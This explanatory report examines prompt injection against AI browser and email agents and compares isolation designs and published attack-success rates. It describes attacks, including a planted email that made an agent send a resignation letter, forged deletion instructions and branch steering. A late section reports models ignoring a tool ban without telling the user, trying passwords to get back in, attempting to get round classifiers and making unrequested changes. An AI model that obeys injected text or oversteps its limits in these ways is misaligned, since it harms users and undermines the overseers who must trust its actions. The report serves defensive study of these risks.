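A developer whose agent resists 99 out of 100 attacks has learned how it handles those 100, but can't guarantee how it will handle others. OpenAI can guarantee that a Dot won't send email during background research, because the Dot has no tool for sending it then. Researchers have tried to build agents that come with guarantees this strong and are still useful. Their designs are easier to compare on a single errand.

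Suppose a user asks a personal agent to summarise her unread email and pay the plumber's invoice. Her unread messages include:

- the plumber's genuine invoice for $480
- a later note in which the plumber thanks her for a cheque, which she has forgotten sending
- a forged invoice in the plumber's name, with a stranger's bank details
- a message telling AI assistants to forward her tax return to an outside address

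The agent could forward the tax return, pay the stranger or pay the plumber twice. The double payment could happen without an attacker. The agent would be paying the right person the amount on a real invoice, as she asked.

### Why training alone cannot exclude prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of every email as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes. Developers can put markers between the parts and train the model to give more weight to some parts than others, but the markers are also input, and nothing outside the model enforces them. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

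Willison, a programmer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Current language models have no separate input for text that must not be treated as instructions. They are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, and attackers exploit the same ability.

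Developers can't solve this by training the model to ignore every instruction in an email, because the user wants the agent to follow some of them. An invoice, for example, is an instruction to pay a sum into an account. The agent has to act on the plumber's invoice and ignore the message about the tax return, and a forger will try to make a message look like one the user would want the agent to act on.

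Training reduces the risk, but it cannot cover every way of wording an attack. OpenAI's automated attacker could test each attack in a simulator and examine the target agent's reasoning before settling on a final version. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. Retraining on such attacks makes the model more resistant to them and probably to others like them.

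Testing has a similar limit. If *n* independent attacks from a fixed population all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a thousand failures, the rate could therefore still be 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who emailed a million users' agents would expect 3,000 successes. The bound also applies only if future attacks resemble the tested ones, and an attacker who studies the defence will look for different ones.

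A model may also resist an attack once and obey it the next time. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, took 20 attacks that a model had ignored and ran each twice more. The model obeyed 18 of the 20 at least once. A single run can therefore make a model look safer than it is, though the result does not measure how often commercial agents fail, because Iqbal had instructed the model to act as a compromised agent.

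None of this proves that prompt injection is impossible to prevent. OpenAI judges that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compares it with scams and social engineering. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". These expert judgements deserve weight because both companies sell agents and would benefit from being able to say the opposite. But neither company offers a proof, and someone may yet invent a model that keeps commands and data apart.

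The guarantees engineers can prove are about the software around the model. If that software gives the agent no way to send email, no message can make the agent do so. The proof assumes that the software works as designed and that its rules match what the user wants. Most of the problems in the invoice errand come from the second assumption.

### The same-origin policy

Browsers have enforced a rule of this type for decades. The same-origin policy stops a script on one website from reading another website's data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define an origin as the combination of three parts of a web address:

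origin = (scheme, host name, port number)

The scheme is usually http or https, the host name is the site's name, and the port is a number that identifies a service on that host. Two pages have the same origin only if all three parts match. When a script tries to read a page's data, the browser compares the script's origin with the page's and blocks the attempt if they differ. A malicious page in one tab therefore cannot read the mailbox open in the next tab, however its script is written.

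The policy lets a user copy an address from an email into a shop's order form, because she has chosen to move it. A browser agent can make the same transfer without anyone choosing it. It reads the mailbox, keeps the text in its working history and later types some of it into another site. The browser treats this as ordinary typing and allows it. If the receiving site contains a hostile instruction, that instruction can make the agent do what the browser would have stopped a script from doing. Iqbal quotes the browser company Brave, which called the policy "effectively useless" once an agent follows such instructions.

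Wang and colleagues tested five agents, including Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, and attackers got all of them to carry private data between sites. The researchers also produced a leak without an attacker. They embedded a page containing private data in a page from another site, then asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to summarise everything visible and type the summary into a text box. It copied the private data across every time. The setup was contrived, and nothing leaked when the agent visited clean pages one after another. But the test shows that a harmless request can break the policy when the user hasn't noticed whose data is on the screen.

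For the invoice errand, the agent has to take the plumber's details from the mailbox to the bank. An agent that could never carry data from one origin to another could not do it.

### Three dangerous conditions and the Rule of Two

Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one prevents the theft. An email agent can easily meet all three, because the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send replies.

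An agent's ability to communicate is hard to remove completely. It can leak data by loading an image or opening a link, because the web address it requests can contain the stolen text. According to Willison, developers usually fix a reported attack by closing the route it used. He distrusts products that try to detect hostile text, and considers catching 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. Wang and colleagues tried five such detectors, and none had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms.

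Willison's conditions describe data theft. The forger in the invoice errand wants money and does not need to receive any private data. Meta's Rule of Two covers this case by widening the last condition. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
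- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only with the approval of a person or some other reliable check.

Without property A, the user's agent would read only messages from trusted senders, such as the plumber's usual address. The hostile message and the forged invoice would not reach it, unless the forger had broken into the plumber's account. But the agent's summary would leave out most of the inbox. Without property B, the agent could not open the mailbox at all. Without property C, it could read everything and prepare the payment, but the user would have to send it. This would stop the theft and any payment she has not approved, but she might still approve the forged invoice.

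The user could also split the errand between two sessions. The first summarises the inbox and cannot act, and the second starts fresh and pays using details she types herself. Meta also allows some changes within a single session. For example, an agent can browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens private systems.

Meta supports the rule with worked examples rather than measurements. It says the rule does not protect users from an agent's own mistakes, and that a design that follows it can still fail if someone confirms a warning without reading it. Meta also says background work is hard to fit within the rule, because asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective. Muse, which Meta released about ten months later, has all three properties, so whether it satisfies the rule depends on how reliable the Sentinel and the approval prompts are.

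### Separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a design that lets an agent read hostile text and still act. It divides the work between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never an email or web page. It writes a short program, which ordinary software runs. The reader processes the untrusted text and returns values to the program, but cannot change the program or call a tool.

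For the invoice errand, the planner might write a program with these steps:

1. Fetch the unread messages.
2. Ask the reader for a summary.
3. Ask the reader for the amount and account number on the plumber's invoice.
4. Pay that amount into that account.
5. Show the user the summary.

The message about the tax return may deceive the reader completely, but the program has no step that forwards anything. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) defines this guarantee, called control-flow integrity, as confining the agent to a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text may influence which planned branch the program takes, but it cannot add a new one.

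The forged invoice can still succeed, because the plan includes a payment and the reader supplies the account number. If the reader takes the number from the forgery, the program follows the plan correctly and pays a stranger. A deceived reader could also leak private text through a field that the plan lets it fill, such as the payment reference. CaMeL therefore needs separate policies on data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a layer that checks each tool call according to where its data came from. A bank policy might accept an account number from the user's saved payees and reject one that appears only in an email. The paper also warns that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that some features of this language prevent strong guarantees about how information flows.

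Policies of this kind are hard to apply when the agent works through a screen. An email tool has named fields for the recipient and the text, so software can check them. But a click at a point on the screen might open a menu or transfer money, depending on what is there. The planner also has to write its program without seeing the screen, so it must prepare for every cookie notice and login page that might appear.

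*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write many branches in advance. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 conditional branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on a benchmark where agents used well-defined tools. On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The researchers counted a task as solved if at least one of a given number of attempts succeeded, so performance may be lower for users who run an agent once.

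Every extra branch is also a path that an attacker may get the agent to take. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, a plan may include a step to close any cookie notice, and an attacker can design an advertisement to look like one. The reader classifies the advertisement as a cookie notice, the program clicks it, and the agent lands on the attacker's site while still following its plan.

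*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called COBRA. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, COBRA fixes which sites, operations and values each branch may use. Separate software then checks the browser's outgoing requests, in which a payment is easier to recognise than in a mouse click. If the task needs a critical value that no trusted source supplies, COBRA asks the user for it before starting. In the invoice errand, it would ask for the plumber's account number instead of taking it from an email.

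The researchers built a benchmark of 101 tasks. Branch steering succeeded in 89.5% of the cases they ran against the plain division between planner and reader, and in 94.4% against an ordinary agent. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark. When the researchers disabled the protection each attack targeted, 87.6% of the attacks succeeded, which is good evidence that the protections were responsible. In four other benchmarks, COBRA stopped all 1,259 attacks that fell within its assumptions, and another 53 fell outside them.

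COBRA kept 97% of the useful work done by a system that only separates planner from reader. That figure does not include any useful work lost through the separation, compared with an ordinary agent.

COBRA's guarantee also assumes that the attacker may know the design but cannot see the plan or adapt to it. COBRA can check individual operations on a site only if the user has approved a description of that site's operations. Without one, its network check can restrict only which sites the agent contacts, so it cannot distinguish a payment to the plumber from a payment to a stranger when both go through the bank's site. The user can also defeat the check by accident if she copies the account number from the forged invoice when COBRA asks for it, because COBRA then treats the number as trusted.

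### Labelling data by the site it came from

Wang and colleagues' system, SOPGuard, extends the same-origin policy to agents by labeling everything the agent reads with the site it came from. When the agent produces new text from several sources, the text inherits all their labels. When the agent tries to write text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses the agent and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

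In the researchers' main tests, SOPGuard reduced unauthorised transfers to zero. Task scores showed no statistically detectable change, and tasks took 2% to 6% longer. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so the tests may have missed partial leaks. Transfers that the user approves do not count as violations, because the policy has always allowed people to move data themselves.

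SOPGuard relies on a model to identify which sources a piece of text came from. The researchers scored each label by dividing the number of sources that appeared in both the correct and predicted sets by the number that appeared in either, so a perfect match scored 1. The stronger models averaged at least 0.955, even with ten sites involved. But attackers can also target the labelling, and attacks designed to mislead it slightly raised the rate of violations.

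A stricter system could give every new piece of text the labels of all the sites visited so far. It would not depend on the model's judgement, but it would ask the user about many harmless actions. SOPGuard gives up some certainty to interrupt users less often.

In the invoice errand, SOPGuard would ask the user before the agent typed an account number from her webmail into her bank's site. This would give her a chance to stop a payment to the stranger. But the warning would not help her tell that the invoice was forged, because it names the two sites, which would be the same for a genuine invoice.

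The tax return is harder to protect. If the agent forwards it from within her webmail, the data comes from the webmail site and the agent types it into the same site. The labels match, so SOPGuard does not intervene. SOPGuard restricts the flow of data between websites, but a mailbox lets its owner send private data to anyone from within one site.

### Controls based on what page elements can do

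Iqbal applies controls within the page. A web page consists of elements such as headings, links, buttons and text fields. A browser limits what each can do, so a link can open another page but a plain paragraph cannot. An ordinary agent loses this protection because it reads the page as a whole, so words in a paragraph can cause it to press a button elsewhere.

Iqbal's system, INTACT, records what each element can do and which company's code created or changed it. It shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a log of earlier operations that contains no text from other elements. The model can propose an action only on that element, and separate software rejects any action the element does not support. INTACT also asks the user before it acts on an element that a third party created or changed.

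This limits what hostile text can do even if it misleads the model. Iqbal tested the design by instructing the model to obey attackers and inserting one attack into each of 1,091 real web pages. An ordinary planner, which read each page as a whole, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got past the planner, and these could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. On harmless tasks, INTACT would have prompted the user for consent in 112 of the 1,091 cases.

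INTACT raised the median planning time per task from 2.5 seconds to 83. Iqbal estimates that running some of the steps in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds but has not built that version. A model acting as judge found that on 3.7% of tasks only the ordinary planner had produced a suitable plan. This is a rough estimate of how much useful work INTACT loses, because the judge looked at the elements each plan had selected and nobody carried out the plans.

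INTACT assumes that the website is honest, which is reasonable for a webmail provider but not for the people who send messages through it. The provider's code displays the emails, so INTACT would probably treat a stranger's message as part of the provider's page. Text in a hostile message still could not make the agent press the Forward button, because the message is not in the model's input when it chooses whether to press that button. But INTACT might treat a link in the message as the provider's own, and the agent could then follow it without asking.

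The planner also cannot carry text from one element to another, so INTACT as published could not copy an account number from an invoice into the bank's form. The user would have to include the number in her request. This keeps the forged invoice from affecting the payment, but she has to do part of the work she wanted to delegate.

### Why a permitted payment can still be wrong

The designs protect the user from different things, as the errand shows:

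| Design | Forwarding the tax return | Paying the stranger | Paying the plumber twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two, with the user approving actions | Stopped if she refuses | Stopped if she spots the wrong account | Stopped only if she remembers the cheque |
| CaMeL without data policies | No forwarding step, but other permitted fields can leak data | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| COBRA | Stopped | Stopped if the bank's operations are described and she supplies the right number | Not stopped |
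| SOPGuard | Not stopped within webmail | She gets the same warning as for a genuine invoice | Not stopped unless she refuses the transfer |
| INTACT | The message cannot trigger the Forward button | The forged number cannot reach the bank's form | Not stopped |

The double payment gets through because these designs enforce permissions, and the user has permitted it. The software can guarantee that the agent takes an action the rules allow. It can guarantee that the agent takes the action that would serve her best only if the rules allow no other. Here the rules allow the agent to pay the plumber $480, but it would serve her best to pay nothing.

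Evaluations can miss this kind of failure too. Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at the time, so COBRA's score of zero does not cover harmful actions within those limits, such as the double payment.

Tighter rules would reduce the possible loss. The user could cap payments at $500 or forbid the agent to pay the same invoice twice, but neither rule would stop it from paying a $480 bill she had already paid by cheque, because the amount is below the cap and the payment records would not include the cheque. She could also check that each bill is still due and then approve the specific invoice, amount and account, but she would then be doing most of the work herself.

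OpenAI advises businesses that authorisation controls must remain effective when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". This is sound advice, since a payment cap limits the damage whatever caused the error. But a control can work as intended and still allow a mistaken payment, such as one below the cap.

Isolating the planner may make such mistakes more likely. An ordinary agent reads the plumber's thank-you note along with the invoices and might infer that the bill is paid. CaMeL's planner never receives the note, so the program will check for one only if the planner anticipated it. In Iqbal's test, the judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary planner's. If the planner does add a branch that cancels the payment when a message says the bill is settled, a stranger could send a false message and leave the plumber unpaid.

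## What controlled tests show

No set of external limits on an agent prevents every harmful action, so developers also need to know how often attacks succeed. Testers measure this by giving the agent an ordinary task, placing a prompt injection in material it will read, and recording whether it does what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work.

Published attack success rates for browser agents range from zero to more than 90%. Some of that range reflects progress, but the tests also differ in their attackers, safeguards and what they count as a success.

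### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic began a pilot of its Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. Jeffrey reports in *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate* that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time in Anthropic's tests until new safeguards cut the rate to 11.2%. In one test, a forged email, seemingly from the user's employer, contained instructions to delete messages for security reasons. The agent permanently deleted them without asking. Willison called the remaining 11.2% success rate "catastrophic". At that rate, an attacker needs about nine attempts on average to succeed once.

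Anthropic later built an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work, and gave it 100 attempts in each test environment. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model obeyed 8.0% of the attacks it encountered with no safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each figure is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The older safeguards hardly helped Opus 4.5, whereas those in the August test had halved the rate. The two tests used different models and attacks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a safeguard can work well against one set of attacks and badly against another.

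The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives more detailed results. Anthropic used 129 web environments that it had kept out of the model's training. Each contained attacks by professional red-teamers, people a developer brings in to attack its own systems. Anthropic chose environments where the agent was certain to see the attack, and a program checked whether the harmful action took place. The agent ran in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product that can use a browser, and the attacker had ten attempts per environment.

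Anthropic ran each model without safeguards and then in auto mode, its strongest protection. Auto mode adds a probe that looks for injected instructions in whatever the agent reads, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. These are the results for models that reasoned in writing before acting:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success, auto mode |
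|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 obeyed far fewer attacks than Opus 4.8, the previous model in its line, but newer models are not always more resistant. Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5 and resisted attacks better. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, did almost as badly as Opus 4.8. Written reasoning raised the rate at which Opus 4.8 obeyed attacks in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%, but in a separate test on programming tasks it lowered the rate from 17.44% to 7.03%.

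The zeros for auto mode are encouraging, but they don't rule out failures. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 0.2%, at 95% confidence. However, the ten attempts in each environment share a page and a task, so counting environments is more cautious. On that basis, attackers might still be able to break into up to about 2% of similar environments.

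The table also omits a configuration that customers use. Anthropic says that Cowork runs the probe even when auto mode is off, but it published no browser results for the probe alone. Its other tests suggest that the probe's effectiveness varies by task. With Opus 4.8, the probe reduced the attack success rate on programming tasks from 7.03% to 2.09%. When the model operated a computer through the screen, which is closer to browsing, the rate fell only from 7.14% to 5.11%.

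Anthropic argues that the probe and the classifier fail independently, because the probe checks what comes in and the classifier checks what goes out. Near-zero results are consistent with that, but to establish it, Anthropic would need to report how often the classifier stops an action after an attack has got past both the probe and the model.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two months later. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the new model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the document.

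### Attackers that learn from the defence

Testers who use a fixed list of attacks write the whole list before they see the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. Suppose a defence stops 99 of every 100 ways of wording an instruction. A tester who picks wordings at random will record a success rate of about 1%. An attacker who can see the results will keep trying against the same defence until they find the wording that works, and can then use it every time.

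Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, on attacks that resemble those on a well-known list, which improves its score more than its resistance to new attacks. "The Attacker Moves Second", a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues on adaptive attacks that bypass defences against prompt injection, argues for stronger testing. Anthropic cites it in warning that fixed datasets can provide "a false sense of security".

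Results for Opus 4.8 fit this pattern. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded in 0.5% of single attempts. Shade, an adaptive attacker from the security company Gray Swan, succeeded in about 7% of its attempts in both programming and computer use. The red-teamers succeeded in 31.5% of their attempts in the browser. The tasks also differed, so the attackers' skill may explain only part of the gap.

Shade, Gray Swan's attacker, combines automated search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. In the programming test, it practised on earlier models and then made 200 attempts on Opus 5 in each scenario. Only 0.56% of those attempts succeeded. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often.

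Anthropic considers its adaptive tests harsher than real life because real attackers usually do not know the details of the target system and risk detection if they try repeatedly. This argument is more convincing for a company's private agent than for a consumer product, because anyone who subscribes to a consumer agent can rehearse attacks on their own account, then use a successful one against other people.

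OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas is an especially strong adaptive attacker because it can revise each injection over several rounds in its simulator. It is a language model that OpenAI trained through reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the agent carried out the harmful task. OpenAI chose this method because such tasks can take many steps, and it may not be clear until the end whether an attack has succeeded. Earlier automated attackers mostly got agents to produce a particular phrase or make one unwanted tool call, while OpenAI's could lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had uncovered.

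Each successful attack shows that a particular method can work and gives OpenAI an example for retraining. But OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts or the attacker's success rate before or after retraining. Users therefore can't tell from this work how likely an attack on Atlas was to succeed, or how much the update reduced that risk.

The attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, so a high success rate would overstate what most outsiders could achieve. If the attacker failed after a long search, that would be better evidence of safety than a failure by outsiders. It would not prove that no attack exists, because a system that learns from its successes may keep searching near them and miss a different approach.

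OpenAI could estimate how many attacks remain undiscovered by comparing what its human testers and its automated attacker found. If people found 40 working attacks and the automated attacker found 50, with 20 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 50 ÷ 20, or 100. With only 5 in common, the estimate would be 400. The result would be rough, because the method assumes that the two searches are independent and that all attacks are equally easy to find, which is unlikely here. Even so, the novelty of the automated attacker's findings is a reason for some concern, since a smaller overlap with the human testers' findings suggests that both groups missed more attacks.

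### Comparing models from different developers

In the same July document, Anthropic compares its models with rivals' on a benchmark that grew out of a public competition in which people attacked leading models. Anthropic built the benchmark with Gray Swan, several other developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It contains 28 scenarios involving programming, computer use and other tools, in which a successful attack might steal or destroy data, or move money. The organisers selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models.

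An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic warns that results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are not comparable, because competitors had developed their attacks against that model.

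Anthropic ran this comparison itself and came out best, which is a reason for caution. However, it tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include safeguards that would favour the rivals. A fixed list also becomes less useful over time. Anthropic stopped using its previous benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

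The comparison covers models rather than consumer products. Muse ran on Muse Spark at launch, but the 16.5% figure does not account for the Sentinel, which checks Muse's outgoing traffic. OpenAI's Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which Anthropic did not test.

The security expert Schneier (2026) responded to these results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He says people are getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, but he maintains that preventing it in general is impossible.

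### Attacks on shoppers, sellers and websites

Independent researchers have tested browser agents for other kinds of harm. In 2025, Evtimov and colleagues released WASP, a benchmark that tests web agents in realistic environments against attackers with limited powers. Like most such benchmarks, it measures harm in relation to the user's task. An attack may instead harm a shop whose product the agent passes over, or the website where the attack happens.

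*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced StakeBench, a benchmark designed to separate these harms. It uses a working copy of an online shop, where the attacker can change only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product descriptions. It applies 22 attack templates to each of 12 product categories, which gives 264 cases. The researchers tested two open-source agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with OpenAI's GPT-5 and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran every case three times with each of the four pairings of agent and model, for a total of 3,168 runs.

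Of the templates, 13 hide instructions in the shop's pages, and the other nine alter the user's own request, which assumes a much more powerful attacker. When the instructions were in the shop's pages, these were the results:

| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded | Runs in which the attack disrupted the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% |
| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% |
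| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% |
| BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse. A model's score in one agent may therefore be a poor guide to its safety in another, because the surrounding software also affects how it reads pages and plans its actions.

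Attacks on sellers, such as those that distort reviews or cancel orders, were the most successful, at 57% to 60% depending on the agent. Attacks on users succeeded about half the time but disrupted the user's task in only about 19% of runs. A shopper who asked for headphones might receive a good pair without learning that the agent picked the brand because of a planted review. This does little harm to the shopper, but the seller of the better pair loses a sale. A test that measures only whether the agent completed the purchase would miss this.

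An attack is also more likely to work if its goal resembles the user's. The agents followed planted instructions 71% to 79% of the time when these promoted another product in the category the user wanted, and 28% to 31% of the time when they promoted a product in a different category. This is a problem for safeguards that compare an agent's actions with the user's request, as a second model does in Google's Gemini in Chrome, because a similar product is more likely to pass the check.

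The researchers also ran a small experiment in which they added false promotional claims to the image of one pack of soft drinks and left the page's text unchanged. Agents chose that pack 10% of the time before the change and 77% after. Adding a low customer rating reduced this to 23%, still more than twice the original share. A safeguard that scans only text would not find the false claims.

These results do not give a failure rate for Muse, Dots or Claude in Chrome. StakeBench covers one kind of shop, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are 2025 models. The researchers did not evaluate defences, so the products' own safeguards might have prevented many of the successful attacks. But StakeBench uses prepared templates, and an attacker who adapted to each agent might have succeeded more often.

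Commercial products have also failed in outsiders' tests. Five agents leaked data between sites in the same-origin experiments, and Jeffrey reported that Brave's researchers got into users' Gmail accounts by planting instructions for Perplexity's Comet on Reddit. Such demonstrations prove that a product had a flaw, but don't show how often a typical user would be affected.

### Errors without an attacker

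A model can become much better at ignoring attackers without becoming better at respecting its user's limits. Anthropic tested each model in about 3,200 simulated sessions, in which an investigator model probed its behaviour and a separate judge model scored the result. Opus 5 behaved recklessly much less often than recent models. But it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8, even though browser attacks succeeded against it less than one-eighth as often.

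Anthropic also monitored Opus 5 while its staff used the model. In one case, the model had instructions not to fetch web pages with a particular tool. In its private reasoning, it noted the rule but reasoned that it did not apply, then used the tool without telling the user. In another case, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation. It tried common passwords, then got in by another route that someone had left open. In both cases, the model acted to complete its task, and nobody had attacked it.

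Anthropic found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. That rate is low, but an agent may produce dozens of responses per errand. If an errand took 50 responses, up to one errand in 200 could include such an attempt. The figure also excludes any attempts that Anthropic's monitoring missed.

Smaller oversteps were more common. When Anthropic reviewed Opus 5's behaviour in training, it often found the model adding fixes and files that nobody had requested. Once, a user asked how some code worked, and the model found a fault and repaired it, having considered asking first and decided not to. It did disclose the change and offer to undo it, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. But a browser agent that made the same kind of mistake might book a flight when the user only wanted to compare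 prices.

OpenAI tests whether its models ask for confirmation when they should. GPT-5.5 scored 94% on general confirmations and almost 100% on financial transactions and high-stakes messages, according to *GPT 5.5*, Zvi's commentary on the model's system card. If the 94% means the model omitted 6% of the confirmations it should have sought, an agent would skip about three of every 50. Zvi thinks the test covers the actions people care about most, but worries that good scores may not carry over to situations nobody thought to test.

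He also reports that unwanted deletions of data have fallen by about two-thirds since GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for programming, and that the data can now be recovered about half the time. He considers this a large improvement but not enough to stop worrying.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its limits. The announcement gives no rates, so it does not show how much overreach remains.

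In all these tests, a model may behave better than it would in real use if it recognises that it is being tested. Suspicions of being tested appeared less often in Opus 5's output than in that of recent Claude models, but Anthropic does not know why. When it analysed the model's internal activity, it also found cases in which the model seemed to be thinking about a grader without mentioning one.

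### How risk grows with repeated attempts

An agent that works every day may encounter many attacks, so even a low rate per attempt can matter. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With a success rate of 0.1%, it is about 10%.

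Real tests usually produce lower figures than the formula predicts. The examples below include Anthropic's results for the browser and for rival models, computer-use results for Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported, and results for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In each example, the single-attempt rate and the observed result come from the same test.

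| Test | Success rate for one attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 28-scenario benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |
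| Opus 5, browser, no safeguards | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but successes cluster in a few environments. In the browser test, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 environments. More than four in ten attempts succeeded in those environments, and none succeeded in the other 118.

A user therefore can't work out from an average rate how quickly the risk will grow with repeated attempts. For example, two agents might each obey 1% of attacks. If the first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt in every environment, 100 attempts would break it in about 63% of environments. If the second always fails in one environment out of 100 and never in the others, 100 attempts would break it in only 1%. However, anyone who uses the second agent in its weak environment is in danger every time.

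The formula may instead underestimate the risk if attackers learn from each failure, because their tenth attempt is then more likely to succeed than their first.

The 63% figure assumes that the agent encounters 100 attacks, so it is also not a user's annual risk of harm. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages a year and 1 page in 10,000 contains an attack. It will encounter one attack on average, and with a 1% success rate the chance of a successful attack that year is about 1%. If 1 page in 100 contains an attack, the chance is about 63% on the formula's assumptions. Laboratory tests measure the success rate, but measuring the frequency of attacks requires observing agents in use. Even a successful attack may cause no loss if, for example, the user notices and cancels a payment.

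### Why the rates are hard to compare

In browser tests of Opus 4.8, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, and in 63% of environments when they had ten attempts at each. With auto mode, they succeeded in 0.08% of attempts and 0.8% of environments. All four figures are accurate, so people can choose which one to emphasize. An article in VentureBeat led with the 31.5%, and someone selling the product would presumably cite the 0.08%.

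The figure for attempts is more useful for estimating how many attacks in a large campaign will succeed, but the figure for environments matters more for a single valuable target, such as a company's finance department, because an attacker can keep trying. Results with safeguards describe the product better, provided the customer has the same safeguards turned on, while results without them indicate what might happen if an attacker got round them.

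Testers also disagree about how to count cases in which an agent never reaches the attack. Anthropic's browser test excludes them. In StakeBench, Wang, Li and colleagues found that one type of attack succeeded 70.8% of the time when BrowserUse started from the shop's home page, but 97.2% when it started at the planted instruction. From the home page, the agent sometimes failed at the shopping task before it reached the attack. A clumsy agent can therefore seem safer than it is, and attacks on it may succeed more often as it becomes more competent, unless its resistance improves too.

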